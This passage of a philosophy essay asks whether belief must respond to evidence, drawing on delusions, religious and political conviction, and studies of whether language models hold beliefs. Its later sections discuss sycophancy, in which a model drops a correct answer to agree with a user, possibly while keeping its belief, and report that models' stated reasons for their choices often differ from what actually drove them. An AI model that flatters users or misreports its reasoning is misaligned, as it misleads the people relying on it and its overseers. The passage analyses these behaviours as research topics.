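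If the objection succeeds, evidentialists need other support for the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief. A pragmatist could then agree with Flores that the parent is able to respond to the surgeon's news, but still think she has good reason not to until her other children are asleep.

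## Beliefs that resist evidence

The hospital parent may lose confidence once she has slept and gone over the surgeon's news again. Some convictions persist against much stronger evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang once woke her husband before sunrise to tell him that she, he and their dog were all dead. He gently said he thought she was alive, but she took this as only his opinion and still believed she was dead.

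Wang had the Cotard delusion, in which people are convinced that they are dead. If she believed this and had no capacity to revise the belief in response to evidence, then belief does not require that capacity. But she may have had the capacity and been prevented from using it, or her conviction may not have been a belief. The same three possibilities arise for religious faith and political loyalty.

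### Delusions

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes delusions as "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, mentions a patient who was sure an acquaintance loved her. He told her on the phone that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was, but she remained convinced.

Some philosophers hold that belief has to respond to evidence. Since delusions don't respond to it, they conclude that delusions must be something else, such as imaginings, acceptances or a mixture of belief and desire. Lisa Bortolotti holds that delusions are irrational beliefs, and concludes that belief doesn't have to respond to evidence.

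One good reason to call delusions beliefs is that people sometimes act on them, even violently. In a review of 260 people with the Capgras delusion, who think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, 18% had attacked a partner they took for an impostor. But many people with delusions live much as they did before, which is odd if they believe what they say.

There is also no sharp line between delusions and ordinary stubbornness. In *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, Bortolotti proposes that we call a belief delusional when it seems central to the speaker's identity and we find it implausible and unshakeable, whether or not the speaker has a diagnosis. On this account, "unshakeable" is partly the listener's judgment, and the listener could be wrong about what would change the speaker's mind.

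Flores thinks both sides are wrong, because people with delusions do have the capacity to respond to evidence, though something usually masks it. By this Flores means that they can respond to facts that count against their delusions, not only to how things seem. Many patients have strange experiences that appear to support their delusions, and nearly everyone agrees that they respond to those.

### How patients treat contrary evidence

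Researchers asked J.K., another patient who said she was dead, whether she could feel her heart beat. She could, but said this didn't show she was alive. She agreed that the researchers wouldn't feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but said her own experience was unique. Flores compares her to someone who is certain she has seen a miracle and concludes that the laws of nature must have failed on that occasion.

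J.K. clearly understood what her heartbeat would normally show. But someone can understand evidence well enough to explain it away without being able to accept it, just as a defence barrister would find an answer to whatever the prosecution said. Flores claims only moderate support from cases like this.

A patient known as LU, who believed she was dead, provides better evidence. When researchers asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother's eyes were closed and that her grandmother didn't move. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week her delusion seemed to have gone. It might have gone anyway, since most delusions eventually do, but she began to doubt it after considering the evidence.

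Patients also avoid evidence. Wang writes that she began to avoid signs that she was alive, and Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions, feared that checking his ideas might deflate them. Flores argues that there would be little point in avoiding evidence that couldn't change one's mind.

This is persuasive about Chapman but less so about Wang. Andy Egan suggested that patients might be avoiding proof that evidence doesn't move them. Flores replies that this credits patients with views about their own responsiveness to evidence and doesn't fit their descriptions of what they were doing. But Wang says that proof of being alive was unwelcome because it "pointed to my insanity", which is close to Egan's suggestion. People also avoid reminders of things they already accept, as a widow may avoid photographs of her husband. And, as Flores concedes, even if evidence would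 have lowered Wang's confidence, it might not have lowered it as much as it should have.

Experiments by Todd Woodward and colleagues seem to count against the claim that people with delusions can respond to contrary evidence. People with schizophrenia revised their strongly held beliefs less than other people did in response to such evidence. Flores answers that this bias isn't confined to delusional topics and also appears in people with milder traits and no diagnosis. If the bias meant that people couldn't respond to contrary evidence, many people without delusions would be unable to revise any strongly held belief. The participants with schizophrenia did revise their beliefs somewhat, and in other tasks they tended to revise them too much. They also found a wider range of explanations plausible, so the evidence may have seemed less decisive to them.

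The Capgras delusion shows how a person's capacity to respond to evidence could be masked for years. A patient recognises his wife's face but doesn't have the emotional response that normally comes with it, so she seems wrong every time he looks at her. Her knowledge of their life together is evidence that she is the same person, but he keeps having an experience that suggests otherwise. A man who had recovered from a similar delusion after a stroke knew that his left side was paralysed. He still sometimes felt that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself that he couldn't.

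### What therapy shows

In cognitive behavioural therapy, a therapist helps the patient examine the evidence for her delusion and test whether it is true. If she gives up the delusion because of what she finds, she evidently had the capacity to respond to evidence. Flores thinks a few sessions are unlikely to have created that capacity.

Cognitive behavioural therapy helps with delusions, but only modestly. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) reviews meta-analyses of randomised trials. Its largest body of evidence on delusions covers 27 trials, with an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.51). This would put the average treated patient ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. The evidence at longer follow-up was inconsistent.

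When a delusion weakens, that doesn't prove the patient responded to evidence, since a sedative might weaken it too. According to the meta-analysis *Trauma-focused psychological interventions for psychosis*, therapies that deal with traumatic experiences reduced delusions by 0.44 standard deviations compared with control groups. That estimate comes from only six studies, and their results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit to considerable harm. Still, if therapies with a different focus can do about as well as cognitive therapy, we can't infer how cognitive therapy works from its average effect.

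Training patients to notice their own reasoning biases would be a more direct way to unmask their capacity to respond to evidence. The review *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* found that three of five meta-analyses reported a significant reduction in delusions, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 0.64, but it graded all this evidence as weak.

A trial by Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, is more informative because it had a better comparison group. The 130 patients were all at least 60% sure that someone meant them harm. Half received a new cognitive therapy. The rest received befriending, in which the same psychologists were friendly and supportive, kept mostly to everyday topics and didn't challenge the delusion. The table gives patients' average conviction in their delusions.

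| Treatment | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | 87% | 49% | 50% |
| Befriending | 86% | 60% | 59% |

Conviction fell by about 27 points with befriending alone. The patients may have learned that at least one stranger was harmless, or they may simply have felt better. Almost all of them were also taking antipsychotic medication. Cognitive therapy reduced conviction by a further 10.7 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). About half of the cognitive therapy patients ended up less than 50% sure of their delusion, compared with about a third of the befriending patients, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in conviction at 12 months.

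Freeman and colleagues report the 10.7 points as a large effect of 0.86 standard deviations. They divide by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow because only people fairly convinced of their beliefs could join the trial. Dividing by the spread at six months gives about 0.34.

The content of the therapy matters more for Flores's argument than the size of its effect. Only one patient completed the module on reasoning, while 88% completed one in which they entered situations they feared without their usual precautions. Someone who walks to the shops without checking behind her, and comes home unharmed, has gained evidence that she is safe. Many patients also worked on worry, poor sleep or low self-confidence, which are plausible masks. The results therefore fit Flores's account well, though better sleep might also reduce conviction without making patients more responsive to evidence.

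Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, reanalysed the trial and found that 14 of the 55 therapy patients began with very high conviction and improved little or not at all. They estimate that patients like these would have done better with befriending. The estimate is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers had to guess from a few initial measurements which befriended patients were similar. If it is right, Flores could say that distrust masked these patients' capacity to respond to evidence, and that they needed a friend before they could use that capacity. Bortolotti could reply that these patients responded to something other than evidence, which had no effect on them.

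Flores infers that all delusions are responsive to evidence because so many different kinds seem to be, and says that anyone who disagrees must produce an exception. The inference is reasonable for most delusions. But a patient who has never responded to evidence in any conditions looks like a possible exception, and it seems unfair to treat her delusion as responsive until someone proves that she couldn't respond.

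### Religious conviction

Neil Van Leeuwen, who objected to Helton's argument with the example of his dog, argues in "Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief" (2014) that much religious conviction is a different attitude from ordinary belief. A factual belief, such as that the bridge is closed, gives way to evidence and guides a person in every setting, whether she is driving to work or planning a holiday. She relies on it even when she imagines something or plays a game. Religious credence mainly influences people in settings such as worship. It responds more to what religious authorities say than to evidence, believers can elaborate on it freely, and they feel that having it is part of being good.

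Suppose a man says in church that God sees everything he does, but on Monday he cheats on his expenses as though nobody could see him. Van Leeuwen can say that the man has a religious credence that God is watching, and that it has little influence on how he acts at work. If so, the credence's resistance to evidence is no problem for the capacity claim, because the credence isn't a factual belief.

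Neil Levy objected in 2017 that religious beliefs are factual beliefs. He argued that ordinary factual beliefs can also depend on context, so context dependence doesn't show that religious belief is a separate attitude. The man in church seems no stranger than a doctor who lectures on the dangers of smoking and lights a cigarette on the way home. She surely believes what she told her students, but either she isn't thinking about it or she wants the cigarette more.

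Flores considers it highly plausible that religious faith is like delusion, a state that can respond to evidence but whose response is masked by factors such as the desire to keep it. The two views differ about what happens when a believer comes to think that the evidence is against her religion. If her faith is a masked factual belief, it should weaken once she no longer fears losing her friends or her hope of heaven. If it is a religious credence, she might keep it without strain, much as someone can go on imagining a holiday she knows she isn't having. Both kinds of believer probably exist, and the same person may be in one state about the age of the earth and the other about the goodness of God.

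The distinction matters for Pascal's wager. Going to mass and acting as believers do seems a good way to acquire a religious credence, even for someone whose estimate of the evidence never changes. Such a convert could have the credence because of its benefits, and Kelly could still be right that nobody's *beliefs* rest on practical considerations. But Pascal's opponent had asked how he could believe, so it would be unclear whether the convert had what the opponent said he lacked.

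### Whether people recognise different kinds of belief

English speakers seem to mark a similar distinction with the words "thinks" and "believes". Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, describe an earlier experiment about two women who refuse aspirin for their headaches. Kerry has tried it many times without success, while Terry's church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Most participants chose "thinks" to describe Kerry's view that aspirin is no cure (62%) and "believes" to describe Terry's (74%).

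Vesga and colleagues ran three studies to see whether the distinction extends beyond religion. In the first, 383 American adults read stories in which someone holds a belief either because of the evidence or for another reason, such as loyalty. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a charity. In one version, Adam cares about the truth and would accept John's guilt if the evidence were strong. In the other, he wants to be loyal and would struggle to accept it even then.

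Participants who read that a character had a reason like loyalty were more likely to say that he "believes" rather than "thinks" (the odds were about 2.4 times as high). They were also more likely to say that he "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it (2.7 times), and to reject describing his belief as a percentage chance (1.7 times). They didn't rate these characters as significantly more certain. The answers differed only in degree, since most participants chose "believes" and "decided to believe" even for characters who followed the evidence.

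The second study, with about 720 participants, reversed the question. Two people agree that there is alien life on earth, but one states it flatly and the other gives it a 98% chance. Participants tended to think that the second person was more interested in evidence and accuracy, and more likely to change her mind. They tended to say the same of someone who "thinks" there is alien life on earth, compared with someone who "believes" it. But the researchers had told participants that one of the two would change her mind and the other would resist, so they had to guess which was which. They might never have drawn this contrast by themselves.

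In the third study, 740 participants judged which of the two people was more likely to have taken a particular action. For some, the action was anonymously giving $1,000 to research on threats from aliens, which makes sense only if aliens exist. For others, it was becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, which shows commitment whether or not aliens exist. In both cases, participants generally chose the person who had spoken flatly, but the preference was weaker for the gift.

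These results don't show whether people recognise two kinds of belief or one kind that loyalty can mask. Vesga and colleagues say their studies weren't designed to separate these possibilities, but they favour two kinds because people often treat loyalty as a good reason for belief rather than a distortion. This argument seems weak, since someone can approve of a mask, just as she can be glad of the padding around a fragile glass. The loyal version of Adam's story also fits masking well, because a man who would struggle to accept strong evidence may still be able to accept it.

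Even if people recognise two kinds of belief, they may be wrong that the mind contains both. Vesga and colleagues treat their findings as only indirect support for the view that there are two. Flores accepts that English speakers mainly use "belief" for religious faith and the like, but says that the capacity claim concerns the other sense, as in believing that there is beer in the fridge.

### Political allegiance

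Suppose a loyal party member says that her party's candidate will win, although he is behind in the polls. She may sincerely believe it because she distrusts the polls. She may instead be showing support, like a fan singing at a football match. Michael Hannon, among others, has questioned whether many political claims express beliefs at all. Or she may really believe it because the belief makes her popular. In "Socially Adaptive Belief", Daniel Williams argues that people sometimes form beliefs in this last way. They unconsciously expect others to reward some beliefs and punish others, and these expectations influence what they believe.

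These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| What lies behind her statement | If someone pays her for a correct answer | If her friends stop caring about politics |
|---|---|---|
| A belief based on distrust of the polls | She gives the same answer | She still believes it |
| A show of support | She probably gives a different answer | She has less reason to say it |
| A socially useful belief | She gives the same answer, at least at first | She may gradually change her mind |

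John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans gave much more similar answers to factual questions about politics when they could earn small sums for being right or for admitting that they didn't know. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore probably came from people giving answers they didn't believe or hiding that they didn't know. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found that substantial gaps between the parties remained when people were paid for accuracy.

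The partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers is good evidence that some partisans believe different things, but a poor measure of how many. Suppose that 60% of the government's supporters and 20% of its opponents say that unemployment has fallen, and that payment reduces this gap from 40 points to 15. Some of the remaining gap could come from people who value loyalty more than a dollar, and some of the reduction could come from people who sincerely believed their first answer but thought harder when money was at stake. Payment can also lead someone to give the answer she expects the researchers to count as correct.

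It also doesn't show that their beliefs can't respond to evidence. A socially useful belief fits the capacity claim if social pressure only masks its capacity to respond, and the last column of the table suggests a way to test whether it does. Such a belief, like the students' judgements of the football referee, might count as held for a practical reason by McCormick's standard but not by Leary's.

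### Whether the concept or psychology should decide

These cases raise the question of how to decide what counts as a belief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think we should find out what beliefs are by studying the mind, not by analysing the concept. Chemists discovered that some of the things people called gold were pyrite. Psychologists might likewise discover that some of the states that store information and guide reasoning and action don't respond to evidence.

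Mandelbaum has defended two claims that make this more than a bare possibility. He and Daniel Gilbert both think that people automatically believe whatever they consider and need a further effort to reject it. Mandelbaum also argues that evidence against an important belief can make a person hold it more firmly. Neither claim refutes the capacity claim, since a person may be able to revise a belief that she acquired without evidence, and may respond badly to evidence that threatens her but well when she feels safe. But the two claims make responding to evidence look less like how belief normally works.

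Flores agrees that science can give us reason to revise a concept, as it did with gold. But she objects that people also use the concept of belief to decide whom to reason with, and psychology can't determine how much that purpose matters. She adds that although it is often hard to tell whether a delusion or a political stance is a belief, the question has a factual answer, and psychology can help find it by investigating whether the person has the capacity to respond to evidence.

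The two approaches therefore agree about LU, whose conviction changed when she considered the evidence. They could disagree about the woman whose brain lesion left her permanently sure that the market was on Fridays. If psychologists found that her mind stored and used this information just as it had before the injury, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have good reason to say that she still believed it. Flores would have to say that the injury had turned her belief into a different kind of state, even though it changed only her ability to revise it.

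Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini proposes a less demanding condition in "Belief's Minimal Rationality". She accepts that beliefs are often irrational, but argues that they must be at least minimally rational, which distinguishes them from imagination and acceptance. J.K. might well meet a condition like this, since she saw that her heartbeat needed explaining if she was dead. Someone who merely imagined being dead wouldn't have to explain it. The woman with the lesion might meet it too, if she at least felt the need to explain why the flyers said Sunday.

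## Whether a language model's statements express beliefs

When J.K. said that she was dead, people disputed whether she believed it, but nobody doubted that she had beliefs. With a language model, a program that produces text, it is also unclear whether it has beliefs at all. If a parent asks a model whether her son will recover from his operation, it may answer that he very probably will. The answer states a belief, but the model may have no such belief.

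### How a model produces a statement

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a large language model (LLM) produces text. The model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A long series of calculations then changes these numbers and carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

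Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the correct token more probable. They then adjust the weights to favour answers that people rate highly, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

Some sceptics say that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's aim with how it achieves that aim. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants rather than those with true beliefs, but humans still came to track the truth about some things. A model might similarly predict text better by representing where New Orleans is.

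This means a model's statements could express beliefs. But a model can also write "New Orleans is in Texas" in a story, and it produces that sentence the same way, token by token, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether the model represents it as true.

### What people infer from what others say

People are usually willing to take each other at their word. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, tested whether this depends on how the speaker behaves, using 5,788 participants in 22 countries. Participants read about Don, who, after a head injury, tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version, he refuses to eat with her or share a bed with her. In the other, he goes on living with her as before. Participants said whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor.

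The researchers excluded 234 people who had misunderstood the story. Among the rest, 91% said that Don believes it when he avoids his wife. When he lives with her as usual, 80% still said so, although many philosophers had assumed that ordinary people wouldn't attribute a belief that fits so badly with someone's behaviour. In this second version, the proportion was clearly above half everywhere except in Iran and in Guangzhou, China.

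Rose and colleagues suggest that people consider sincere assertions first, and look at other behaviour only if there are none. The 11-point difference shows that some participants didn't follow this rule strictly.

If people applied the same rule to chatbots, a chatbot's answers would be enough for them to attribute beliefs to it. But the rule covers only sincere assertions, and speaking sincerely means, roughly, saying what you believe. The story didn't say that Don was sincere, but all 25 English speakers whom the researchers asked informally thought he probably was. We can ask whether Don is reporting his beliefs honestly because we can assume he has some, which we can't assume about a language model when the question is whether it has any.

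### Standards for belief

Interpretationists think that whether something has beliefs depends on how well beliefs explain what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of this view. On that version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

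Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that being predictable isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. We can predict exactly what a clock will do without supposing that it believes anything. Having behaviour that fits some set of beliefs and desires isn't enough either, because a strange enough set will fit any behaviour. If a model got every question wrong, we could say that it knew the answers and wanted to mislead us. Interpretationists therefore ask what a rational agent with the system's information would believe.

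Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, since models mostly just output text and researchers can't reward them with money for winning a bet. But researchers can inspect and change every number in a model's calculations. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal marker that separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. The more fully the marker meets four conditions, the more it resembles belief:

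- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things on which the model should have true beliefs, such as common facts.
- Coherence: it treats related sentences consistently. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same marker works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the marker helps to determine what the model outputs. If researchers reversed it for "Umbrellas help keep people dry", the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

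In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel thinks that internal structure doesn't matter in itself to whether something has beliefs. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, so something with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer.

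Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. He therefore introduces "belief*", which is like belief but doesn't require consciousness. To have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, a model should consistently say so when asked, and its other answers should often reflect this when relevant. He thinks people might forgivably end up just calling this "belief".

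These standards differ on whether belief must respond to evidence, as Flores and Helton think it must. Interpretationism requires this indirectly, because rational agents change their minds when they get new evidence. But a model could meet both conditions just given for belief* and still answer "Paris" whatever the evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions don't require responsiveness to evidence either. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs were reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well. Oddly, a model trained only on texts that put Paris in Italy might then reasonably represent Paris as being in Italy but fail the test of accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for models with such unusual training. They leave open how a model's beliefs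 should change during a conversation.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what the models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given details such as age and medical history. Other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The rest described social science experiments, and the question was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

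The researchers used 16 prompts for each case. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen him. The other 12 told the model how to decide, and did so in three ways that should lead to the same decision. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability that he has the disease is at least 33.3%.
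- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.

If *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected value of the bet is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. If screening a healthy patient counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from screening and 2*p* from not screening. Screening therefore has the lower expected loss when 1 − *p* is less than 2*p*, which again means *p* is above 1/3.

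If the bet wins *r* points, or missing the disease is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If a model puts the probability at 25%, it should decline the bet that wins 2 points but accept the one that wins 4.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z*, which is between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, their statistical model is

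log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *q* are ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). The values of α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case. Because β has to be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, the test would be too easy, since a single number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers.

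The researchers used about four fifths of the cases to estimate α and β for each prompt. In the remaining cases, they inferred *z* from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite value of *z*, while weaker models were only slightly and erratically more likely to decide "yes" when *z* was higher. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

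In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions of a new kind. For example, they estimated a rule from the prompts about thresholds and costs and used it to predict which bets a model would accept. They also estimated rules in two areas and applied them to the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. This is better evidence for something like belief than the original result, because an ordinary statistical pattern wouldn't necessarily carry over from kidney disease to Werewolf.

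For the best models, the probability a model stated was a good measure of *z*. That probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models were also sensitive to framing, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed another way. People who dislike risk might do the same, and Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they compare in detail. Terra's thresholds were also the closest to those in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

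### Why prediction doesn't prove belief

Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. For example, a hospital calculator might work out a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age and blood pressure, and a programmer could easily make it accept or decline bets based on that risk. That one number would then predict all its answers perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believed the patient was ill.

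An interpretationist might reply that we can explain the calculator more simply by describing its formula, whereas nobody wrote a formula for the language models, and they answered questions about kidneys, werewolves and surveys. This seems a real difference, but one of degree. The experiment gives good evidence that the strongest models have something like belief* about the questions it covered. It can't show that they have beliefs in Schwitzgebel's full sense, because it doesn't address consciousness.

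The study also provides limited evidence about the constitutive claim. The models gave different answers about different patients, so their answers depended on the information they were given, but so do the calculator's. Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether a model that had already stated a probability would revise it when given new evidence about the same patient, or merely because a user objected.

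### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers often look for internal markers of truth with a probe, a small separate program that predicts whether a sentence is true using only some of the numbers inside a language model as the model processes the sentence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did this well. Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something other than truth that went along with it in the original sentences.

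In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used newer probes to test models against the four conditions. They found that large models were highly sensitive to truth, and that using a probe to guide changes to a model's internal numbers reliably changed what the model did. The markers found by probes trained on varied material worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts.

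Mendozza and Søgaard changed an internal state of a model and observed different behaviour, which is evidence that the state helps to produce the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's study doesn't provide such evidence, because a single number might summarise a model's 16 answers even if nothing inside the model corresponded to that number.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that such evidence can show the state is a belief. A probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two would coincide for most test sentences. Their main worry is that the state might be acceptance rather than belief, as when the hospital parent buys a cake for her son's return. An internal state that worked like acceptance could influence a model's output on many subjects and be fairly coherent.

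Friedman and Duede say philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance in two ways. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what a person accepts can change with the stakes. To find out which a model has, researchers must change the evidence or the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. They think probes are useful, but that researchers should start with how models behave in different kinds of conversation.

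Smolin and Wilder's experiment already does part of this, because it changes the stakes without changing the evidence. If a model treated a patient as more likely to be ill whenever missing the disease would be very harmful, it would choose screening at lower values of *z* than its instructions implied. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds stayed close to the instructed ones, which is some evidence for belief rather than acceptance. But nothing was really at stake for the model, since the costs and points were only words in a prompt.

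Friedman and Duede's test may also be too strict. They mention the view that human beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. If so, a model whose answers vary with context might still have beliefs.

### Stated and actual grounds for a choice

A model's statements about why it did something may be inaccurate, even if its statements about the world are a good guide to what it will do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to give the most important reason for the choice. Each drug was low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it, and neither drug was better in every respect. Other versions of the task concerned public policies and software.

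The researchers used each model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is two levels safer and drug B is one level more effective, safety contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 in favour of A and efficacy contributes 2 in favour of B. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the model will probably choose A, and safety will have influenced the choice most.

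In 100 new problems for each version, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one the researchers had inferred only 61.0% of the time. The stated reasons still weren't random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models hardly ever gave that attribute as their reason.

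In some of the mismatches, the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases when these contributions were most similar, but in only 11% when they were furthest apart. To check the other mismatches, the researchers removed one attribute from the descriptions of both options in 314 of them. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. This suggests that the inferred attribute usually mattered more, though the stated one also had an effect.

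McCormick's interviewer, who favours a man without realising why, would also give a poor account of his choice. Because we already think he has reasons, we say that he has a motivating reason he is unaware of. Freedman and Toni claim much less for their models, speaking only of a weak form of "superficial belief" limited to these decisions.

Freedman and Toni's results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a capable model's stated probabilities predict its decisions well. One explanation is that a model's stated estimates are more reliable than its accounts of what influenced its choices. Another is that Freedman and Toni tested mostly small models, such as GPT-5-nano, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were less consistent.

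### What the believer would be

Suppose the parent asks about her son in two separate conversations with the same model and gets the answers "very likely" and "about even". If the trained network is the believer, it seems to have contradicted itself, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the two just disagree.

Smolin and Wilder investigated this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each area. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, but this doesn't show that the variation was large. If all the answers about a patient were between 10% and 14%, the reasoning could account for half of the variation and still make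 little difference.

The researchers also used some of a model's answers to predict others. The predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning, but they were usually still useful when the reasoning differed. This suggests that conversations with the same network tend to share beliefs, if they have any, but that those beliefs can diverge. People may likewise reach different conclusions when they think about a question on different days. But they usually remember what they thought before, whereas one conversation with a standard language model has no access to another.

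A model can also take on different personas, answering as a cautious doctor in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in another. Wilder asks whether the network is more like a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or like one agent that keeps its own beliefs whichever persona it adopts. If it is one agent, the conspiracy theorist's statements may be no better evidence of its beliefs than an actor's lines are of the actor's beliefs.

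What we count as the believer affects whether a model's beliefs can respond to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's weights are normally fixed while people are using it. If the trained network is the believer, nothing the parent types can permanently change what it believes, although further training could. If the believer is a single conversation, the surgeon's latest figures can change its beliefs as soon as she enters them. A persona is harder to classify. A model playing someone who never changes her mind may repeat a claim whatever the parent shows it, then drop the claim when the parent ends the role play. The instruction to play that role would then resemble one of Flores's masks.

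## Whether a model's stated beliefs follow evidence or approval

Suppose the hospital parent asks a language model whether most children recover from her son's operation, and it answers that they do. She says she doesn't think so, and the model apologises and agrees with her. This looks like sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user more than the user's evidence warrants. But the model's change of answer could have several causes, and not all of them involve a belief that goes against the evidence.

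### Four explanations of one reply

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model updated on testimony, treating her opinion as evidence and giving it about the right weight | The change is small, grows with the user's expertise, and is just as large when someone else who knows as much gives the opinion |
| Its belief changed without evidence to justify the change | The change is larger than her opinion warrants, and the new answer carries over to related questions and decisions, even ones she won't see |
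| It kept its belief and said otherwise | It gives its old answer when she can't see it, or its decisions and internal markers of truth still fit the old answer |
| It had no belief | Even before she objected, its answers varied with the wording of the question, and no single degree of belief would have predicted them |

Smolin and Wilder's experiment makes it hard to deny that the strongest models have something like beliefs about the questions it covered, but it is still a serious possibility that small models have none. The other explanations can each be partly true. For example, a model might give the parent's opinion a little weight as evidence and then agree with her more strongly than its new degree of belief supports.

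### How much one opinion should count

Suppose the model is 90% confident that most children recover. Suppose also that a user like this parent would deny the claim with probability 0.6 if it were false and 0.4 if it were true. After she denies it, the model's confidence should be

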